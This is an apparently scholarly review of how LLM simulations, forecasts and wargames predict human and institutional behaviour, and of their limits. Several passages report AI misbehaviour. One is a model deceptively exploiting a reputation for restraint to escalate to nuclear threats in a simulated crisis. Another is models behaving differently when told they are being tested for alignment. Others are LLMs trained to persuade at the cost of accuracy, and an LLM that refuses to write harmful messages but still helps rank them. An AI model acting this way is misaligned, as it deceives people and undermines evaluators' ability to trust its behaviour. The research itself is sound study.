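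Cooperation among the agents fell at first and then levelled off, as it had among people. In a network where everyone had four neighbours, agents cooperated 29 percent of the time on average, and people 37 percent. But the agents were too similar to one another, with a standard deviation in individual cooperation rates of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people.

The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from humans. After an agent cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from a human's by an average of 39 percentage points when the same share of neighbours cooperated. After an agent defected, cooperative neighbours had the opposite effect on its next choice from the effect they had on a human's. The researchers then made a fifth of the agents choose at random, which brought some results closer to the human ones but did not correct the agents' decision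 rules.

An invented example shows why this matters for steering. Suppose that each member of a simulated society cooperates with a probability of 15 percent plus half the share of neighbours who cooperated last time. In the real society, the probability is 45 percent minus half that share, because people take advantage of cooperative neighbours. Both societies settle at 30 percent cooperation, so anyone who compares only the totals will think the simulation is accurate. If somebody then pays enough people to cooperate that everyone else sees half their neighbours doing so, the simulation predicts that cooperation among those who were not paid will rise to 40 percent, but in the real society it falls to 20 percent.

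Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce an overall trend and still be inadequate for designing interventions. The Chicago team in the Ground Truth program misunderstood its simulated city, but it could correct its choices by testing them on that city. Someone who uses LLM agents in place of people tests choices only on those agents, and may not discover the error until the real intervention fails.

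### The dispute over validation

Most early work on LLM societies did not check for such errors. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective evidence that their simulations were valid, and 15 offered no other evidence. Typically, people or LLMs judged whether the agents' behaviour was believable, or the researchers pointed out a resemblance to a known social pattern without measuring it.

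In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) accept that a simulation need only be believable to help with brainstorming or to show that a pattern can arise, but they object when researchers then use it to test policies. Suppose simulated users of a social network become polarized. The cause might be the recommendation algorithm, the pattern of connections or the wording of the agents' instructions. A new algorithm will reduce polarization only if the old one helped cause it, and a believable conversation between agents is not evidence that it did. They ask researchers to state which part of the simulation represents which real cause, and then to look for evidence that could prove those claims wrong.

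A second group of critics worries that simulation results depend on details that should make no difference. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They described the agents' character either in prose or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. Agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given prose. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had little effect.

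Ye and colleagues want researchers to vary such details before drawing conclusions, with the strictest checks for claims about policy. They answer three objections:

- All research methods are sensitive to such choices. They agree, but point out that other fields have developed standard ways to test for it.
- LLM agents are not people, so researchers should use them only to suggest hypotheses. They reply that researchers already use such simulations to test policies, and that a result which survives an audit deserves more weight than one that does not, though less than evidence from people.
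- Full audits cost too much. They suggest checking the details most likely to affect the particular claim, and reporting what remains unchecked.

Jacy Reese Anthis and seven co-authors had defended the method in a 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They argued that its known problems are tractable and that researchers can already use it for pilot and exploratory studies. Much of the criticism is compatible with this, since Ye and colleagues also ask for less evidence when a simulation only suggests ideas. Someone steering an institution may need only suggestions if they are cheap to try there. The disagreement matters more when the first real attempt is expensive or cannot be undone.

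A steerer does not need to imitate people if the target is a group of LLM agents, like Wang and Saxena's simulated traders. But the result with GPT-5.2 suggests that testing inputs on the model the agents use may not be enough, because the agents' exact instructions can completely change their behaviour.

Auditing a simulation of a human institution cannot replace comparing it with real people. DeepSeek's agents hardly reacted to the change of format, but they could still be consistently wrong about how people behave. Researchers can compare simulated survey answers with real ones, and the votes of simulated central bank committees with those of real committees. To find out whether a simulation can guide efforts to steer an institution, they also have to compare its predictions with what people do after an intervention.

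## Predicting how people respond in experiments

A randomized experiment measures how people respond to an intervention, such as a letter or a payment. Researchers divide participants at random, give one group the intervention, and compare the groups' average outcomes. Random assignment means the groups would otherwise have behaved alike on average, so the difference is the effect of the intervention, called the treatment effect. A forecast of a treatment effect is an interventional prediction, and researchers can score it as soon as the experiment ends.

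### From simulated answers to a forecast

Suppose a city wants to know whether a letter about road deaths would increase support for lower speed limits. An analyst can use an LLM to forecast the letter's effect as follows:

1. Describe a person to the LLM, for example a 52-year-old woman in Ohio who finished high school and supports neither party.
2. Show the LLM the letter or, for the comparison group, nothing.
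3. Ask how that person would rate the policy from 1 to 7.
4. Repeat this for hundreds of other people who together resemble the population, and average the answers in each group.
5. Subtract the average without the letter from the average with it.

If simulated support averages 4.6 without the letter and 5.0 with it, the forecast effect is 0.4. Suppose real people average 4.1 and 4.3, an effect of 0.2. The simulation overstates support by 0.5 without the letter and 0.7 with it, but most of that error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so the forecast effect is off by only 0.2.

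An LLM that measures public opinion badly may therefore forecast effects fairly well. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. In a companion report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that "digital twins", which simulate particular people, estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Some of these errors would cancel in a comparison of two experimental groups, but others would not. For example, if nearly every simulated person already supports the policy, the letter can raise support only slightly, and the forecast effect will be too small.

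An analyst can also skip the simulated people, describe the experiment to the LLM and ask for the result.

### Seventy survey experiments

In a July 2026 *Nature* study, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested the simulation method on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments included 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts.

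A correlation of 1 means forecasts and results lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on a slightly different set of 476 effects, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so the model was not just recalling published results. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for such studies, and for LLMs that anyone can download and run. A company can watch for misuse of an LLM it offers online, but not of a downloaded copy.

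However, GPT-4's forecasts were around twice the size of the real effects, according to a commentary by Bickley, of the economics school at Queensland University of Technology. He also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. An experienced campaigner might therefore gain from the model even if it forecasts no better than they do.

### Right order, wrong size

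Forecasts can correlate highly with real results and still have large errors, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose three letters raise support by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and an LLM forecasts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is 2 points. Like the exaggerating model in the committee example, this LLM picks the best letter but gets the sizes wrong. If it always doubles effects, an analyst can halve its forecasts, but a correction factor estimated from American surveys may be wrong for other people or other kinds of input.

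A model's predictions can also correlate highly with results across many experiments even when they rank the treatments within each experiment badly. The table gives invented results for two campaigns, in percentage points.

| Campaign and letter | Actual effect | Forecast effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling, letter A | 10 | 24 |
| Recycling, letter B | 11 | 22 |
| Recycling, letter C | 12 | 20 |
| Abortion law, letter A | 0 | 4 |
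| Abortion law, letter B | 1 | 2 |
| Abortion law, letter C | 2 | 0 |

The correlation across all six letters is 0.95 because the forecaster correctly predicts that people change their minds more easily about recycling than about abortion. But within each campaign, it ranks the letters backwards. Someone steering an institution usually has a fixed goal and must choose how to reach it, so they need the ranking within a campaign to be right.

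A better test of these predictions is the megastudy, a large experiment that compares many interventions aimed at the same outcome, such as dozens of messages encouraging people to get vaccinated. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, and found lower correlations between predicted and measured effects than in their main archive, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The correlations may be lower partly because interventions with the same aim often have similar effects, which are hard to tell apart.

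Even forecasts that correlate weakly with true effects can help someone who has many drafts to choose from. Suppose the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and both true effects and forecasts follow bell curves. The draft with the highest forecast then beats a random draft by r × m percentage points on average, where r is the correlation between forecasts and true effects, and m is the expected highest value when there are as many draws from a standard bell curve as there are drafts (1.54 for ten drafts, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand).

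| Number of drafts | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 2.75 |

At a given correlation, going from ten drafts to a thousand roughly doubles the gain. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.4 and a thousand drafts does about as well as one with a correlation of 0.85 and ten drafts. Since an LLM can write and score a thousand drafts cheaply, a mediocre forecaster may be enough. The calculation assumes that the forecasts are as good for unusual drafts as for ordinary ones, which is doubtful when the search selects for extremes.

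Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to assess several uses of the forecasts, including choosing interventions, pilot testing and identifying findings that need replication. They also surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks. To study misuse, they tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a Covid-19 vaccine. Bickley notes that an LLM may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone find the most harmful ones in an existing collection. Safeguards that only stop an LLM from writing such messages would not prevent this.

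### Field experiments and experts

Survey experiments measure what people say, usually right after they read something. In a field experiment, researchers change something in people's ordinary lives, such as job training or a housing voucher, and measure what they do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested forecasts of 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, which had 1,261 conclusions in total.

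Claude extracted each experiment's set-up and conclusions, then wrote two false alternatives to each conclusion. If the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, one alternative was that vouchers increase it and the other was that there is no relationship. GPT models then had to pick the true conclusion. The best, GPT-4o, was right 78 percent of the time when it reasoned before answering. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, although a guesser who assumed that published studies usually find some effect would do better.

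Chen and colleagues asked each question 20 times. The models were right nearly every time on 71 percent of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18 percent. Asking an LLM the same question again is therefore a poor way to detect a mistake.

Chen and colleagues conclude that experiments about complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas are harder to predict, but their evidence is weak. None of these topics significantly affected accuracy by itself, though some did in combination with the tone of the conclusion. For example, the models tended to do better on positive conclusions about ethnicity than on negative ones. Topic and tone together explained less than 8 percent of the variation in accuracy, and they had no statistically significant overall effect in the most accurate set-up.

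GPT-4o was most accurate on papers from 2024, after its training data ended in October 2023. That is some evidence against memorization, but its training data may have included drafts of those papers, since economists often circulate drafts for years before publication. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used a stricter test, with results that were not public before 2026 and LLMs whose training data ended before then. The LLMs also had to predict the size of each effect, not just its direction.

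Vivalt collected forecasts of 889 effects from 39 papers and expressed the errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so that errors in studies of income and exam scores could be compared. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome where half the people say yes, that is 2.7 percentage points. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than assuming that every intervention has no effect, or that each has the average effect found in the other papers.

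The forecasts' mean squared error was 0.0218. Its square root, 0.148, is almost three times the median error, so a minority of large misses accounts for much of the squared error. A steerer who relies on one forecast risks getting a large miss. Even a typical error of 2.7 points could lead a steerer to prefer the worse of two letters whose effects differ by 1 point.

LLMs can sometimes predict experimental results about as well as human experts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared LLMs with 119 human experts on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, an older model. Because these correlations come from a single experiment,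 the small difference between GPT-4 and the experts is weak evidence that GPT-4 forecasts better. In a second study, participants from a university pool forecast more accurately when they could consult a GPT-4 chatbot. Access to such a model could make steering considerably easier for someone who cannot consult a large group of experts.

### Training on past experiments

The LLMs in these tests had no special training for the task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. They used 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. In studies outside its training data, the spread of the model's answers matched the spread of people's answers 26 or 36 percent better than before fine-tuning, depending on the version of the paper. The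 fine-tuned model, with 14 billion parameters, also beat GPT-4o by 13 percent.

The improvement was far larger, 71 percent, when the model had trained on some of a study's conditions and had to predict the others. A company is in a similar position when it has sent its customers nine different offers and wants to predict the response to a tenth. An organization with years of records from its own experiments might therefore forecast much better than an outsider with the same LLM. However, these figures measure how well the model reproduces the whole range of answers, and a model could improve at that without getting better at ranking interventions.

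A few real answers can also correct a model that exaggerates effects. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated answers an unreliable substitute for people but proposes using them as an extra measurement in real experiments. In a simple version, researchers randomly assign 10,000 people to get a letter or not, record what 1,000 of them do, and have an LLM predict the behaviour of all 10,000. Suppose the predicted effect is 8 points among everyone and 9 points among the 1,000, but the measured effect among the 1,000 is 4 points. The model overstated the effect by 5 points among the people the researchers could check, so they subtract 5 from 8 and estimate an effect of 3 points. Under suitable conditions, such estimates are right on average however bad the model is, and a good model makes them more precise.

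A firm with millions of customers can afford such a check, but an applicant before a single committee cannot.

### A simulated feed and a real one

A social media company can steer its users by changing what they see. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. They gave 13,835 simulated users an age, gender and level of education, and showed each one a feed of 40 real Twitter posts at every one of 20 steps. The simulated users all ran on GPT-4o-mini and could like, comment, repost or follow.

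| Change to the feed | News actions per user per step | Share of actions that involved news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two posts replaced with news | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four posts replaced with news | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts, shown as posted by celebrities | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Two news posts, moved to the top | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues compared the plain replacements with an experiment in which other researchers changed what YouTube recommended to real people. The share of news rose by 11.99 percentage points in recommendations and by 16.29 points in what people watched, so each extra point of exposure produced 1.36 points of viewing. In the simulation, each extra point of exposure produced 1.33 points of engagement with two news posts and 1.11 with four.

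The agreement is weaker than it looks, because users who clicked on posts at random would score 1, with news making up the same share of their clicks as of their feeds. Only the amount above 1 needs explaining. It was 0.36 on YouTube, and 0.33 and 0.11 in the simulation, so the agents came close in one case and fell well short in the other. The two studies also measured different behaviour on different platforms.

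Li and colleagues found no comparable human experiment for the other two changes, including moving news to the top of the feed, which did best. That change worked mainly because the agents focused so heavily on the start of the feed. Even in unmodified feeds, 70 percent of their actions concerned the first three of the 40 posts, whether or not those posts were news. People also favour posts near the top, but they scroll, whereas the LLM received the whole feed as one block of text. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect. Anyone who used the simulation to choose an intervention would have picked moving news to the top, the change whose apparent success depended most on a possible quirk of the LLM.

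### Models of particular people

The forecasts so far concern the average person, but steering people may also involve predicting how a particular person will react. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to LLM agents. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*, the agents reproduced each person's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as that person did when answering again two weeks later. For example, if a person repeats 80 percent of their answers, the agent gets 68 percent right.

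*AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a newer study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they represented. Even an accurate twin may not help much with steering people, because it could predict what they think without predicting what would change their minds.

To choose the right message for each person, a model has to predict interactions, meaning how a message's effect depends on who reads it. LLMs seem to be worse at this than at predicting main effects, which are averages over everyone. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. Interactions are also harder to measure in people. With two equal groups, the difference between their treatment effects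 has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many participants.

Suppose half of a city's residents are drivers and half are cyclists. One letter raises support for lower speed limits by 6 points among drivers and 4 among cyclists, and another does the reverse. Sending everyone the same letter raises support by 5 points. Sending each resident the more persuasive letter raises it by 6, so even a perfect model adds only 1 point. A model that matches 60 percent of residents correctly adds 0.2 points. Personalization adds much only if people differ a lot in what persuades them and the model can predict which message works better for each person.

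### How much personalization adds to persuasion

Large experiments have generally found that personalizing messages does little to make them more persuasive. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, some tailored to the reader's personal details and some not. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance.

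Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 LLMs about political issues. Personalizing the conversation added less than 1 percentage point on average, much less than other changes did. Models given a basic instruction to persuade moved opinions by about 8.3 points, and models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved them by about 10.6. Training the models specifically to persuade increased their effect by up to 51 percent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

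One of the training methods closely resembles the steering loop. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn of the conversation, an LLM wrote at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This made LLMs that anyone can download about 2 percentage points more persuasive. A model of what persuades people in general was more useful than facts about the particular person.

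A smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seems to point the other way. Its 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given facts such as the participant's age, education and politics, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in debates with a person. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people. But the 81 percent estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 26 to 161 percent. It also compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it gives only indirect evidence about how much the personal facts added. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because it compares personalized with unpersonalized conversations in a far larger sample.

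Both experiments used the kind of facts people give in a survey. Someone trying to steer a regulator may know much more about its officials, such as how each has ruled for ten years, who appointed them and which embarrassments they want to avoid. No experiment of this kind has tested whether such knowledge improves predictions more than demographic details do. The models of 2026 may also use personal facts better than the models in these experiments did.

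### From one person's answer to a committee's decision

Nearly all these experiments record individuals' separate answers, usually to a single message or conversation. An institution combines its members' views under rules, which can magnify or cancel an effect on individuals. Suppose each of a committee's five members has a 40 percent chance of voting for a request, and a better letter raises this to 45 percent. If they vote independently and the majority decides, the committee's chance of approving the request rises from 32 to 41 percent, a larger increase than for any single member. If the members instead always follow the chair, only the letter's effect on the chair matters, and there may be none.

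Members also bargain. A member who finds the letter convincing may still vote against it in return for a colleague's support on another issue, and an official who would approve a request may expect a superior to overrule the decision. Even an LLM that perfectly forecasts each person's private reaction would miss both. The experimental evidence applies most directly where one official decides alone and quickly, such as a clerk sorting incoming applications.

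Participants in a survey experiment read a message once, little depends on their answer, and they never hear from the sender again, so they have little reason to be suspicious of the message or prepare for another. These experiments therefore don't measure how a committee that reads hundreds of applications is likely to adapt.

Researchers could in principle assign letters at random to whole committees instead of individuals. They would need about 450 similar committees in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 32 to 41 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. There are enough school boards and town councils for this, but not enough central banks or military commands.

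## Wargames and models of adversary leaders

Researchers cannot assign letters at random to military commands, so armed forces study how commanders respond by using wargames, structured exercises in which players take the roles of opposing leaders or commanders. The players choose moves, and an umpire or a computer works out the results. The organisers can run the same battle twice, change only the advice that one commander receives, and compare the scores.

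A wargame's result describes how particular players acted in one scenario. A retired officer who plays an insurgent leader may know the tactics well, but does not risk death or being replaced by a deputy. The rules also determine which moves succeed. If the scoring awards territory to whoever uses more force, force will look effective. A wargame can therefore show that a method predicts skilled people who are trying to win, but not that it predicts the decisions of a real command.

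### RAID

From 2004 to 2008, DARPA funded RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), software that predicted what an enemy would do next in an urban battle. RAID searched through moves and countermoves by both sides, so its forecast of the enemy depended on what the friendly force did. It also recommended friendly moves. A separate component inferred each enemy team's mood and goals from its behaviour. These inferences matter because an enemy's most likely move can differ greatly from its best one, as Kott and Ownby point out in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015).

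*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005 and was written by two people who worked on the RAID program. In each simulated battle, a commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 insurgent teams in one square kilometre of a city. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents and were free to use any tactics. The commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts who made the same kinds of prediction. The insurgent players were not told which they were facing, and said afterwards that they could not tell.

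RAID was clearly better than the staff at predicting where enemy teams would be up to 30 minutes later; the staff's errors were about twice as large on average. RAID detected four of the insurgents' nine feints and the staff three, a difference too small to mean anything.

It is less clear that RAID helped commanders fight better. They scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of battles, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 24 percent of the time. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of that difference at 81 percent, below the usual standard of 95 percent.

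The organisers told commanders to follow RAID's general recommendations, so any gain may have come from its plans rather than its predictions. But a commander at this level would not normally have four experts to consult during a battle, so the gain over a commander with no help could be larger, though the experiments did not test this.

The battles were also easier to predict than real ones. Both sides could see the position, strength and movement of every unit, so the insurgents could not hide. In one battle, RAID labelled an enemy team cowardly, the commander left the nearby flank exposed, and the team never attacked. But the organisers had told certain teams which emotions to act out, and players acting frightened may behave differently from frightened fighters in a real battle.

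*Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) reviewed the whole program and reported that RAID's estimates of the enemy were significantly more accurate than the staff's. More accurate estimates also correlated with better battle scores. The staff tended to apply a learned pattern and discount evidence against it, which often led to gross errors when the opponent kept changing tactics. In a later demonstration, a lightweight version of the software, LG-RAID, ran on equipment carried by individual soldiers and vehicles.

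### From enemy teams to enemy leaders

RAID mostly predicted the movements of small teams. Kallisti, a DARPA effort from 2025, aims more broadly to model an adversary's beliefs, risks and rewards.

It helps to separate a commander's estimate of the chance of success from how the commander weighs defeat against victory. In an invented example, two commanders both decline to attack a bridge. The first thinks an attack has a 30 percent chance of success and considers defeat as bad as victory is good. The second thinks the chance is 60 percent but considers defeat three times as bad as victory is good. The first would attack if the chance seemed to be above 50 percent, and the second only if it seemed to be above 75 percent.

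Now suppose somebody leaks a report to lure the two commanders into attacking, and it convinces both that the chance is 65 percent. The first commander attacks and the second does not. A model fitted only to their past behaviour could not have predicted this difference, because until then they had done the same thing. Testing each commander with a small provocation might reveal the difference, but could also start a battle.

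Even a perfect model of a commander's mind would not capture how the whole command behaves. Kott and Ownby note that uncertainty, errors, trust and fear spread through networks of leaders and affect what an army does. They say that CADET, an earlier tool for planning US Army operations, ignored these effects and the emotions of the people fighting.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Anyone can easily simulate a leader by prompting an LLM to play a president. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, describes a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War United States and Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Newer models have since replaced all three.

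In each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 actions described in words. Payne scored each action by how far it escalated the crisis, but the models did not see the scores.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
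| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 250 | Nuclear test or remote detonation as a demonstration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of 5 points won the game outright.

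The next table shows how well each model forecast its rivals' actions.

| Forecaster | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne's main text gives the average errors for the nine open-ended games, which had no deadline in the scenario. The appendix gives the same figures for all 21 games, and its forecast counts fit the whole tournament.

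Payne calls the models generally accurate, but their average errors are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. If a model forecasts a formal diplomatic protest (3 points) and the rival launches a full-scale assault (80 points), the error is 77 points, which is less than Claude's average. Some forecasts were also easy. About 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 or so forecasts came from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went above 125. Payne's table does not compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last action, so it does not show how much their reasoning added.

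### A forecast that failed on turn 11

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in its four open-ended games against other models, and it lost all of them. In the games with a deadline, its average action rose from 78 points to 200, and it won six of eight.

One of those wins came in a 12-turn standoff with Claude over a strategic territory. The side with more territory at the end would win. By turn 11 Claude led by 3.98 points and was close to outright victory. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude wrote that this "suggests their resolve may be cracking". It also noted that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back.

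Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, at 250 points, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities, at 850 points, and went on to win outright.

Claude had identified the danger but gave it too little weight. Restraint keeps a player's options open only while turns remain, and GPT-5.2 had few left. Its behaviour in the first ten turns was weak evidence of how it would act near the end of the game, because it had not yet been in that position. The poker programs had a similar problem in situations missing from their records.

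An average error can hide a single large miss. If a forecaster is off by 50 points on eleven turns and by 600 on the twelfth, the average error is about 96 points, almost the same as GPT-5.2's average for the tournament.

Gemini made a similar mistake in a 20-turn game about the survival of its regime. On turn 19, it cited GPT-5.2's pattern of saying one thing and doing another, and forecast an all-out conventional attack (100 points). GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes (725 points). The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and it changed this choice to an all-out nuclear attack (1,000 points). Gemini could not have predicted the accident, but its forecast was also 625 points below the action GPT-5.2 chose.

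Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so intentionally. In the game against Gemini, GPT-5.2's public signal on turn 19 matched its choice of 725. Under the rules, Gemini could not see that signal until the turn was over.

The scoring probably made late attacks more attractive. A player who was behind could regain territory by acting much more forcefully than its rival, and it faced no consequences after the last turn. Real leaders sometimes face deadlines, such as an ultimatum or an election, but they rarely know that a crisis will end at a fixed time and that whoever holds more territory at that point will win.

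The most important limit is that the rivals were other language models. The scale included eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose one in any game. A system that learned to forecast from these games would never predict a concession, although human leaders do make them, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he agreed to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.

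### Did the threats work?

A threat is an attempt to steer the other side's behavior by promising a particular response. Payne counted 285 explicit threats in the form "if you do this, we will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude only 34, but their success rates were almost the same, at 27 and 29 percent.

Rivals de-escalated after 27 percent of threats, and Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded. But this rate does not measure the threats' effect, because some rivals would have de-escalated anyway. The threats helped if rivals de-escalated less often after similar turns without a threat, and made things worse if they did so more often.

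The simulated accidents could provide better evidence about the effect of escalation because they happened at random. The chance of an accident was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on how risky the model rated the situation. A researcher could compare rivals' responses with and without an accident on turns that had the same accident probability and intended action. Accidents happened on 46 turns, probably too few for a precise answer, but an LLM tournament is easy to repeat.

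### The same exercises with people

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to Payne, the LLMs were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting a particular leader. The models tested are now several generations old.

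*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) tested six newer LLMs on four exercises that students at US universities had already played. Three were about tensions in the Arctic, the Middle East and around Taiwan, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a country or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, with three to six options for each type. The LLMs received the same briefings and options. The table shows how often they made the same choice as the students.

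| Model | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Choosing at random would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, depending on the number of options, so no model clearly did better than guessing in round two.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that agreement between models and people fell from round one to round two because both start from similar rules of thumb and then diverge as the situation develops. But part of the fall occurred because the wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round, so its 18 decisions raised the average for round one and were missing from round two.

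Another class of students might also have chosen differently, so low agreement does not necessarily mean that the models behaved unlike people. Even perfect agreement would show only that an LLM can predict how students in the United States act when they play China or Russia.

An LLM may also give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied which country the model was advising and put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 percent across models. Seven of the eight models recommended these options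 most often when advising North Korea.

Someone who asks a simulated leader a question once may therefore mistake a chance answer for a prediction. Asking many times gives a spread of answers, which could be useful if real leaders in such situations vary in the same way. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show whether they do.

### How one sentence changes a simulated leader

Anyone who plans to rely on a simulated leader should test it first, but the test may change how the model answers. For *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (September 2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models to act as the leader of a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high and low levels of five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian casualties. Each model rated every scenario ten times unchanged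 and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

The sentence lowered the average rating of willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all 20 models. It also changed which factors mattered most. The table shows how much the ratings changed when each factor went from low to high, in standard deviations of each model's ratings. A high probability of success and high domestic support raised the ratings, and the other three factors lowered them.

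| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian casualties | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military casualties | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

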